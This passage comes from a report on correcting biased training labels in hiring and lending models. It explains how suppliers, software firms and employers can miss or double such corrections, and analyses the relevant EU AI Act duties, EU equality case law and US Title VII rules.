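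In a double correction, two organisations offset the same bias without realising it. Suppose the software company learned of the 40% miss rate from an early version of the dataset, so it uses a threshold of 0.30 for group B and 0.50 for group A. If the agency has since changed the data, the results can be wrong in several ways.

| What the agency did | Threshold for group B | True chance needed, group A | True chance needed, group B |
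|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 50% | 83% |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected all 200 false labels | 0.30 | 50% | 30% |
| Corrected 120 false labels | 0.30 | 50% | 36% |
| Corrected 120 false labels | 0.50 | 50% | 60% |
| Reweighed the records | 0.30 | 60% | 36% |

The cases with 120 corrected labels show why a note such as "labels reviewed for bias" is not enough. A software company that ignores the note will favour group B, and one that takes it to mean that the labels are now accurate will favour group A. After the second review found a random 120 of the 200 missed cases, 80 out of 500 were still missed, or 16%. The right threshold is therefore 0.84 × 0.50, or 0.42. The company can calculate this only if the agency tells it what remains uncorrected.

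The software company and the supermarket chain can also both apply the same correction. If each divides group B's scores by 0.6, a group B applicant with an 80% chance gets a score of 133%, which is impossible and should reveal the error. But a group B applicant with a 50% chance gets a plausible 83%, and ranks above a group A applicant with an 80% chance.

Each company that builds on a language model can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that users normally do not see. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each company can see only the prompts it added. If three companies each add an instruction to avoid stereotypes, none of them knows how strong the combined instruction is.

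Nagireddy and colleagues saw corrections overshoot in this way when they combined methods, and *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) covers 50 further combinations. The researchers in these studies applied every correction themselves, so they always knew which ones had already been made. Companies in a supply chain may not know what others have corrected, and may not even have a record of their own adjustments. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) reports that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the thresholds or later processing that shaped a particular result.

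The supermarket chain could detect both mistakes with Ayres's comparison of borderline applicants. If 83% of those from group B are qualified, nobody has corrected the bias. If only 30% are, two organisations probably have. The chain would need about 50 borderline applicants from each group to distinguish a difference of 20 percentage points from chance.

### A shared duty with defined handovers

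The three organisations could instead divide the work according to what each can do. The agency would correct the labels where the evidence allows and measure the error that remains. The software company would compensate for that error and test the model. The supermarket chain would decide on any redress, monitor the results and report problems to the other two.

For this to prevent missed and double corrections, the agency would have to pass on:

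1. What "suitable" means, who applied the label and what instructions they followed.
2. The estimated miss rate for each group, how uncertain it is, and whether the mistakes are concentrated among certain people, such as those who studied abroad.
3. Every correction so far, with the original labels kept beside the new ones.
4. Any weights or other compensation it has added to the data.
5. The errors it knows about and has not corrected.
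6. A version number, so that a buyer can tell when an adjustment is out of date.

The STANDING Together recommendations already include much of this. The remaining miss rate is the most important addition, because the software company needs that number to set a threshold. The list of uncorrected errors is the best protection against a missed correction, because without it a buyer might assume the agency had found no errors.

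The software company would then pass its own record of adjustments to the supermarket chain and state whether the scores already include them. Widder and Nafus suggest documents that each organisation adds to as a model changes hands. The chain could use such a document to report that its B recruits were doing better than their scores predicted.

Organisations should pass on evidence as well as conclusions, because errors can accumulate in summaries. Hopkins and colleagues considered an employer that has to explain its hiring decisions by combining explanations from the companies behind its software. They proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the number of companies in the chain. In simulations with invented data, people who followed the combined explanations would also have needed to change more to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

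Sharing a duty across many roles can dilute responsibility so much that nobody has to answer for the outcome, as *No One to Blame* (2026) describes. The organisations can reduce this danger by giving each task to one of them and naming a single contact for applicants, who should not have to find out which company made the mistake. The supermarket chain is the natural contact because applicants already know it, and it could recover the cost from the agency or the software company if either was at fault. The tasks also have to move when an organisation changes its role, as Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act requires when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system.

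Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if every company cooperates, no single one can see enough to audit the whole system, so they recommend testing the system as the employer uses it. The supermarket chain could do this by sending paired applications, like those used to test reviewers, through the complete system. This would reveal unequal treatment without anyone disclosing their code, although the chain would need the software company's records to find the cause.

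Handovers are easiest to arrange between companies that have a contract. Someone who downloads a free dataset may never have contact with the people who made it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) therefore advises policymakers to consider how a system reaches the public when they assign responsibilities. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that large providers depend little on any one customer and can impose contract terms that deny liability for what happens when customers use their services. A small employer that asks such a provider for its miss rates and thresholds is unlikely to get them unless the law requires the provider to share them.

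## European Union law: what must be corrected, by whom, and with what data

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require some suppliers to share such information. It also sets quality standards for training data and limits who may use sensitive personal data to correct bias. Older equality laws restrict how far employers may treat applicants differently because of their group.

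Most of the Act's rules on bias cover "high-risk" systems. These include the systems for hiring, lending, education and welfare listed in Annex III, and AI that serves a safety function in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A company can exempt an Annex III system by documenting why it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people, as a tool that scores job applicants normally does.

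The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as their general starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by then is exempt from the duties until its provider significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore escape the duties for years. Its provider might put off a redesign that would reduce bias, because the redesign would trigger all the duties at once.

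### What Article 10 requires of the data

*Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to the provider of a high-risk system. In the hiring case this is the software company, even though the agency's reviewers made the mistakes. The provider must manage its training, validation and testing data in ways that suit the system's purpose. Three of the required practices concern bias directly:

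- Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider examines the data for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.
- Under Article 10(2)(g), it takes appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.
- Under Article 10(2)(h), it identifies gaps and shortcomings that prevent compliance, and works out how to address them.

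Point (f) gives special weight to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if an employer retrains a model on its own recruits after the model rejected group B's applicants, the new data will not show how those applicants would have done the job. The provider must also formulate its assumptions about what the data measure. The developer of the US health-care algorithm would have had to acknowledge that it used cost as a measure of need.

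Article 10(3) requires datasets to suit the system's purpose, represent the relevant people well enough, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. Their statistical properties must also suit the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider can meet these requirements with a combination of datasets, filling a gap in one with records from another. Recital 67, an explanatory passage quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), extends these requirements to labels. The 200 false labels in the hiring files are therefore errors under Article 10(3), and their concentration in group B is a bias under Article 10(2)(f).

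*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) finds the rules for high-risk systems inconsistent because some concern the data and others the output. A revised version interprets Article 10(2)(g) as a duty to reduce bias as well as look for it, and argues that the measures must go beyond technical ones. Non-technical measures could include new reviewers or clearer labelling instructions.

### Whether a provider may compensate in the model instead

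Suppose the software company knows about the false labels, leaves them in place and lowers group B's threshold to 0.30. No court has decided whether this would satisfy Article 10, because the duty does not apply yet, so the answer has to come from the article's wording.

Some of the wording favours the company. Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate" measures, including mitigation, and a lower threshold mitigates the effect of the false labels. Article 10(3) requires accuracy only to the best extent possible, so it cannot oblige a bank to find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

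But Article 10(1) requires the provider to develop the system from datasets that meet the quality criteria, and a threshold does not change the dataset. The company would still have to show that it could not reasonably have removed the errors. At 15 minutes each, a second review of group B's 700 rejected applications would take 175 hours, about a month's work for one person, so the company could hardly argue that this was impossible. Pointing out that the agency holds the applications would not be enough either, if the agency would review them again for a fee.

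On the most convincing reading, a provider must correct what it reasonably can and compensate for any bias that remains. Where nobody can correct the records, as in the bank's case, compensation may be the only appropriate measure left, in which case Article 10(2)(g) arguably requires it. The table applies this reading to the methods described earlier.

| Method | Effect on the dataset | Enough for Article 10(3)? |
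|---|---|---|
| Second review | Removes most or all of the false labels | Yes, if finding the rest would be unreasonable |
| Reweighing | Equalises the groups' totals but leaves the false labels | Possibly for missing records, but not for false labels that someone could correct |
| Massaging | Corrects some labels and falsifies others | No |
| Group-specific threshold or fairness constraint | None | Only if nobody can reasonably correct the labels |

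Testing data must meet the same standard. A company that compensates for bias in the model therefore needs accurate test labels, even if it cannot correct all its training data.

The technical documentation must state how accurate the finished system is for specific groups, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026). Even a provider that corrected every label in its training data would therefore have to look for differences between groups that arose in training.

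In the college case, a training college had excluded group B. The labels are accurate, so the company has nothing to correct under Article 10(3). It must still examine whether relying on the labels could lead to unlawful discrimination, but Article 10 does not require it to compensate for the college's exclusion of group B.

### What deployers and model developers owe

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a deployer such as the supermarket chain must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Input data are what the system processes in use, such as new applications, so this duty does not require the chain to correct the agency's labels. But if the chain's application form had no space for foreign qualifications, the system would use incomplete information to assess applicants who had studied abroad, and the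 chain would be responsible.

The chain must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the chain has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Finding that 83% of borderline applicants from group B were qualified, against 50% from group A, might well be such a reason. The chain must tell applicants that it uses the system, but Article 26 does not require it to publish the thresholds.

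The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model that other companies build on, has lighter duties, which have applied since August 2025. *Article 53* of the Act requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model, and to publish a summary of the training content. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own obligations. Annexes to the Act set the minimum contents of both kinds of documentation. Authorities can ask how the developer looked for bias in the data, but the documentation for other companies need only cover the data's type, origin and curation.

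None of this obliges the developer to correct a bias in its training data. Meding considers the rules on general-purpose models less specific than those on high-risk systems. The company that builds a high-risk system on the model therefore has to deal with any bias the system inherits, and cleaning its own data may not be enough. In experiments reported in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), language models fine-tuned on corrected text did not consistently do better on bias tests. The company also needs to test the finished system with realistic job descriptions and applications.

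### Who becomes a provider, and what others must hand over

A company can take on a provider's duties without building anything. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's text, lists three ways in which this happens:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

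An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become a provider under the AI Act, because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Adjusting a threshold could count as a substantial modification if the original provider had not planned for it and the change affected the system's compliance. A cautious provider would therefore state in its instructions which thresholds it has tested and which changes a customer may make.

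The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a condition in a chatbot's terms would have all the duties of a provider and no right to this help.

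Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service, component or process. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Datasets are not on the list of supplies. A labelled dataset might count as a component, or the labelling as a service. Schnurr assumes that data suppliers are covered, but the agency could dispute this.

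Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, so someone who publishes a free dataset has no duty to its users under this rule. This exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The developer of a free model may therefore need an agreement even if it is exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53, which apply to open-source models only if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It is hard to see how this would work when thousands of companies can download a model without contacting its developer.

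Schnurr wrote the June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. The series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are Schnurr's own. The paper proposes that a company supplying data could tell the provider:

- what type of data it supplies and what they generally contain
- whether it has checked or improved their quality or corrected bias, and by what methods
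- how it manages the data at each stage
- any quality measurements, records of the dataset's composition, known gaps and results of bias tests that it has.

A supplier that used data to train a model would give the same details for its training, validation and testing data.

This would prevent many double corrections, because the software company would learn that the agency had already reweighted or relabelled the records. It would do less to prevent missed corrections, because the agency would share the results of bias tests only "where available", and an agency that had never estimated its reviewers' miss rate would have nothing to report. A provider could make measuring that rate a condition of the contract.

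Schnurr also proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts. If the agency had hired another firm to label the applications, the software company would ask the agency, and the agency would ask the labelling firm. This is more practical than separate agreements with companies the provider may not know exist. But errors can build up as each company summarises what the last one reported, as Hopkins and colleagues found with explanations of hiring decisions. Each company should therefore pass on the original measurements with its summary.

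Other proposals would protect suppliers. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4), and they could refuse requests unrelated to a specific duty. They could also rule out high-risk uses of their products, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and accepted it. For highly sensitive information, such as where data came from, Schnurr suggests disclosure to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the provider. That might satisfy a regulator, but if a miss rate were withheld from the software company in this way, the company could not use it to set a threshold.

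### Using sensitive data to find and correct bias

To find out whether a model treats an ethnic group unfairly, a company has to know who belongs to that group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids using this information because ethnic origin is one of its "special categories" of personal data, which also include religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company that compares men with women only has to follow the ordinary data protection rules.

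Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act in place of a similar paragraph in Article 10, provides an exception. The provider of a high-risk system may use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases covered by Article 10(2). It must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
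2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the provider applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents and controls that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
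6. The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The amendment extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The EU reasoned that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk list, such as some tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a(2) states that the permission does not oblige these companies to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary and that the law clearly define its scope. Companies can already use the permission to prepare before the high-risk duties apply.

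The fourth condition limits who can correct what. The software company may not pass its applicants' ethnic origin to the supermarket chain, and the chain may not send its own records back for testing. Each has to obtain the information separately or do without it. They can still exchange aggregate figures that identify nobody, such as a 40% miss rate, which are enough to set a threshold. They could also send the software to the data. Recital 69 of the Act mentions technology for training systems without moving or copying the raw data between companies. The software company would then have to make sure that its staff never saw the records.

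The agency is in a weaker position because the wording of Article 4a does not cover a company that only sells data and is neither a provider nor a deployer of an AI system or model. Unless it has another legal basis, such as applicants' explicit consent, the agency cannot use their ethnic origin to check its reviewers' work. It may therefore be unable to measure the bias in the labels, even though it is best placed to correct them.

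Article 4a also affects the choice of method. Group-specific thresholds for ethnic groups require every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the system is in use. This is hard to reconcile with Article 4a, which permits the use of such data only exceptionally and requires its deletion once the bias has been corrected. A fairness constraint can work with data on group membership that is used only during training. A second review may need this data only to check the result.

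### The draft standard on bias

The Act leaves the details of terms such as "appropriate measures" to technical standards. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that complies with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard for bias will be prEN 18283, from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the German standards institute DIN, its scope includes bias in data and bias from design choices in the model. A related standard, prEN 18284, will cover the quality of datasets.

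Neither standard is final. The draft on bias opened for public comment in October 2026 and could still change considerably. A related draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its vote at the start of the year, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The EU nevertheless cited the quality management standard in October. Companies can already consult a technical specification on treating bias in classification, but *Standardised bias?* stresses that it is not a standard.

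According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026), a provider following the draft identifies the groups at risk, starting with the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it chooses a fairness measure, justifies the choice and decides how large an error it will tolerate. It records all this in a "bias profile" before it runs any tests. Otherwise, it could see the results first and pick whichever measure made its system look fair, a practice Meding calls "fairness hacking".

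Testing is compulsory for the data and the system's outputs but only recommended for real-world outcomes. This is a serious gap for hiring systems, because a tool can pass a test on its outputs when the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. The later performance of recruits might reveal those mistakes. Napolitano also objects that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and that most Annex III providers assess their own systems. A rejected applicant could not find out that the company had chosen, for instance, equal opportunity over demographic parity.

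In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who led the working group, gave an earlier outline of the standard. It had one section on methods to reduce bias in raw data and labels, and another on methods to reduce the impact of that bias. The standard therefore seemed likely to recognise compensation as a legitimate method, but the outline did not settle whether a provider could compensate for bias it was able to correct. If the final text allows this, companies will have a strong argument for compensating alone, although a standard cannot override Article 10(3).

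Davenport's group did not try to standardise the rules on sensitive data, because they permit its use rather than require it and because the group did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". A company that relies on Article 4a will have to judge for itself whether using the data is strictly necessary.

### Equality law and adjustments for group membership

EU equality directives apply to employers whatever software they use. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Meding notes that it does not require intent, unlike disparate treatment in American law. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Meding's example is a lender that ignores age but refuses people with grey hair. An employer can justify indirect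 discrimination by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but this general defence is not available for most direct discrimination.

Using the uncorrected model in the reviewer case is probably indirect discrimination if the model ignores group membership but still scores group B's applicants lower because of other features. Finding qualified people is a legitimate aim, but a model that misses qualified members of one group is a poor way to pursue it, especially when the employer could have had the labels corrected. In the college case, the employer would have a better defence if the job really required the training.

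Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have applied these ideas to algorithms. Napolitano reports that in 2025 they found Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminatory. In France, women made up 93% of those who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are designed to reach the people most interested.

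Correcting the labels is the safest remedy under equality law. If new reviewers apply the same standard to every application, nobody loses an interview because of their group. Setting a different threshold for each group is riskier. If the threshold is 50% for group A and 30% for group B, an applicant from group A with a recorded chance of 45% is rejected, while an applicant from group B with the same chance gets an interview. This looks like direct discrimination against group A.

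In the reviewer case, the employer could answer that the two applicants are not in a comparable situation, because the model underestimates one of them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, does not appear to have ruled on such an adjustment. The argument is risky because in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. However, the insurers were using sex to predict risk, whereas the employer would be correcting a known error in its scores. To make this argument, the employer would need good evidence of the miss rate.

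If an adjustment goes beyond correcting errors, the employer must rely on positive action, an exception that allows some advantages for disadvantaged groups. The Court has set the limits of this exception mainly in cases about women in public employment. *Kalanke* (1995) concerned a city of Bremen rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men for promotion wherever women held fewer than half the posts. The Court rejected the rule because the priority was absolute and unconditional.

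Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court accepted a similar German rule that made an exception where reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The employer had to assess every candidate individually and objectively. The Court recognised that women may have worse chances than equally qualified men because of prejudice, so an employer may do more than treat equally qualified candidates the same.

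Two judgments in 2000 are closer to the college case. In *Abrahamsson*, the Court rejected a Swedish rule that let a sufficiently qualified candidate from the under-represented sex become a professor ahead of a better-qualified one. In *Badeck*, it accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were under-represented. An interview gives a candidate a further opportunity but does not decide who gets the job.

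A threshold of 0.30 in the college case would be hard to defend under these judgments. The employer would automatically prefer an applicant from group B with a 35% chance of being qualified to one from group A with a 45% chance, without considering either individually. *Badeck* helps the employer because only interviews are at stake, but the women in that case had to meet the requirements of the post. An employer that wants to offer redress would be safer inviting additional applicants from group B who are known to meet the requirements. For ethnic origin, the relevant directive allows member states to adopt positive action, so a private employer should also check that its national law permits the measure.

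Wachter and colleagues read EU law as aiming at more than formally equal treatment, a reading that supports some redress. The Court's judgments partly support that aim but leave little room for a fixed adjustment that no one reviews.

### One hiring system and four companies

Suppose the recruitment agency sells its labelled applications to the software company, which uses them to adapt another developer's language model. The supermarket chain buys the finished tool to choose whom to interview. The groups differ in ethnic origin, and the agency's reviewers missed 200 qualified applicants from group B. The table shows each company's duties once the high-risk rules apply.

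| Company | Legal role | Duties | Use of ethnic data under Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agency | Data supplier | Probably a written agreement to give the software company the information it needs | Not covered |
| Base-model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, a public summary of training content and a written agreement with the software company | Allowed, but no duty to look for bias |
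| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Examine and correct the data, compensate for what remains, test and document the system | Allowed where strictly necessary |
| Supermarket chain | Deployer and employer | Check input data, monitor the tool, inform applicants and comply with equality law | Allowed, but no duty to look for bias |

The software company has the main duty to get the labels corrected, but it needs the agency to do the work, so it should make a second review part of their contract. The agency can avoid the problem with ethnic data by asking new reviewers to reread all 1,200 rejected applications, 500 from group A and 700 from group B, without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. This would treat both groups alike and, at 15 minutes per application, take 300 hours.

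The software company then has to find out how much bias remains, including any that comes from the language model. It could test for bias using applications from volunteers who state their ethnic origin, keeping this information to itself and deleting it afterwards. If a gap remains, a fairness constraint during training would raise fewer legal problems than a threshold that depends on each applicant's ethnic origin. The base-model developer does not have to retrain its model, but it must give the software company enough information to understand the model's limitations.

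The chain cannot defend a discrimination claim simply by blaming its software, because it decides whom to interview. It should obtain the test results before buying the tool and compare them with how its recruits perform. If it sells or uses the tool under its own brand, it becomes the provider and takes over the duties in Article 10. The software company would then have to give it documentation, details of known failures and access for testing.

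Compliance with most of the duties in the table remains voluntary until 2 December 2027. If the tool rejects a qualified applicant from group B before then, the applicant would have to rely mainly on equality law and bring the claim against the chain.

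## American and British law: which adjustments are allowed and who is liable

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to find and reduce bias in their training data. An American employer deciding whether and how to correct a hiring model must therefore look mainly to anti-discrimination law. The main statute for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The hiring case below assumes that groups A and B differ in race.

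### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII forbids two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, whether or not the employer is hostile. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

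A disparate-impact case has up to three steps:

1. The applicants identify a practice and show that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity and that it refused to adopt.

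Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disparity. A model that copied the reviewers' marks would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.6. In the reviewer case, the employer would struggle at the second step because the model would reject people who could do the job, and a second review of the files would be an obvious alternative at the third step. In the college case, the ratio would be the same, but the employer could defend itself by showing that the job required the training.

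The two rules conflict when an employer tries to correct a model. The employer has to compare the groups to discover a disparate impact, but if it then changes decisions because of race, it may commit disparate treatment. Group A applicants can sue for disparate treatment on the same terms as anyone else. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence.

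### Different cut-offs for different groups

The 1991 amendment to the statute made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the simplest form of compensation, in which an employer accepts A applicants above 0.50 and B applicants above 0.30. The ban has no exception for a cut-off that offsets a proven error, so a carefully measured 40% miss rate would not make the lower threshold lawful.

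Treating the same model score differently because of an applicant's race looks like disparate treatment whether or not the score is a "test", a word the amendment does not define. An employer would therefore gain little by arguing that a model's score for an application is not a test.

Congress was responding to race-norming. In the 1980s the federal employment service gave employers aptitude test scores that ranked each candidate within their own racial group. The feature repair proposed by Feldman and colleagues also relies on ranks within each group. An employer that applied it to new applicants' test results by race or sex would probably break the law, even though the repair changes the data and not the model.

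The ban does not cover every protected group. The federal law on age discrimination, which protects workers aged 40 and over, lets an employer favour an older applicant over a younger one, as the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004). Federal disability law does not let non-disabled applicants sue for discrimination because an employer favoured a disabled one. Federal law may therefore allow a lower threshold that offsets bias against older or disabled applicants, though some state laws are stricter about age.

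### Ricci and the timing of a correction

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), firefighters who had done well on written and oral promotion exams sued the city of New Haven, Connecticut, for throwing out the results. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The ten highest scorers, who were first in line for eight vacancies, were all white. After seeing the results, the city discarded them because it feared a disparate-impact suit.

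The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. The city had discarded the results because of race, which is disparate treatment unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates did not meet that standard by itself, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good but less discriminatory alternative.

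Until someone rereads the files, the employer in the hiring case knows only that there is a gap in the totals. If reviewers find 29 qualified people among 100 rejected B applicants and none among 100 rejected A applicants, the employer has direct evidence that the labels do not measure what the job requires. In the college case, the same review would find no such evidence, and the gap alone would be a weak reason for abandoning the results.

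The Court was stricter about changing scores than about designing a test. It considered "banding", in which an employer rounds scores and treats everyone in the same band as equal. The Court wrote that New Haven would have violated the ban on adjusting scores if it had adopted banding after seeing the results to raise minority candidates' scores, even though the same rounding would have applied to everyone. But it accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

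Correcting labels fits the second category well because the changed labels belong to past applicants, and nobody loses a result they were relying on. As under EU law, the employer is safest if the review covers both groups' rejected files with group membership hidden. Even finding only 120 of the 200 misjudged applicants would raise the ratio of selection rates to 0.84, above four fifths.

### Whether a developer may use race when designing a model

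Many methods fall between a second review and a racial cut-off. A fairness constraint, for example, uses group membership in training but lets the finished model apply one rule to everyone. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the law does not treat every such use of race as discrimination. Because developers make many choices in building a model, she argued, there is no single correct version that an applicant has a right to. A developer that checks several models for racial disparities and picks a fairer one has therefore not necessarily taken anything from group A. Kim accepts that basing an individual decision on race is different.

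The passage on test design in *Ricci* supports this argument, as does a later case about a selective public high school in Virginia. The school board had replaced its admissions test with criteria that did not mention race, partly to admit a more diverse class. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

Kim's argument is strongest when the developer makes the model better at predicting who is qualified, by correcting labels or choosing a better target. It is weaker for a fairness constraint, because the model may compensate by using proxies for race. A group A applicant could argue that the developer had used those proxies to build in a racial preference. The developer could reply that the constraint offsets a known fault in the labels, but this reply fails in the college case, where the labels have no fault.

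Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts might strike down many fairness methods as a form of affirmative action. They saw a safer model in government contracting cases, where courts had allowed some racial preferences if a public body could document discrimination it had played a part in and match the remedy to it. Under this approach, a public employer would have to measure its own reviewers' miss rate and could correct only for that.

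Three years later, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court still recognised remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law as a possible justification for using race, but it rejected remedies for the effects of discrimination in society at large. Ho and Xiang's argument therefore partly survives for the reviewer case, but the judgment weakens it for an employer that wants to compensate for what an unrelated college did. The case concerned the Constitution and the statute on federally funded institutions, not Title VII, although Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that the two statutes use similar language. Because the 1991 amendment bans racial cut-offs outright, Ho and Xiang's approach could at most help justify methods that do not change scores or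 cut-offs.

*United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) closely resembles the college case. Craft unions had long excluded Black workers, so few had the experience that an aluminium company required for skilled jobs. The company reserved half the places in a new training programme for Black workers, and the Supreme Court allowed it. The Court has never overruled that decision, but an employer relying on it now would take a considerable risk. Opening a training programme to everyone who lacks the qualification, whatever their race, would be safer.

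The table puts the main methods in order of legal risk when the groups differ in race or sex.

| Method | Where it uses group membership | Position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Second review of all rejected files, group hidden | Only to check the result | Safest |
| Reweighing or a fairness constraint, with one rule for all applicants | In training | Unsettled |
| Massaging | To choose whose labels to change | Risky, because it falsifies labels by race |
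| Feature repair by rank within each group | To change each new applicant's scores | Probably unlawful |
| Group-specific threshold | To set each new applicant's cut-off | Unlawful |

The edit to a language model's activations that Karvonen and Marks tested would probably be among the most legally defensible adjustments, because it applies the same operation to every application and does not require knowing anyone's race.

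### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It told federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to review their existing rules and lawsuits. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, moved to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

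The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, so a lender that set different credit-score thresholds by race, as Hardt and colleagues did in their tests, would break the law. Regulators had long read the Act as also covering disparate impact, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to abandon that reading. The Act permits special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the Bureau also proposed to stop commercial lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for them.

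These measures weaken public enforcement but cannot remove disparate impact from Title VII. A rejected applicant can still sue after filing a complaint with the EEOC, but now has to find a lawyer and pay for the statistical analysis, which is hard for someone who knows only that an application failed. Employers would still be unwise to ignore a biased model, since a later administration could resume enforcement.

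The federal government has also opposed state laws on AI bias. When Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. The department argued that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. If courts accepted that argument in full, Title VII's disparate impact rule would probably be unconstitutional too. Justice Scalia had predicted this conflict between disparate impact law and equal protection in *Ricci*.

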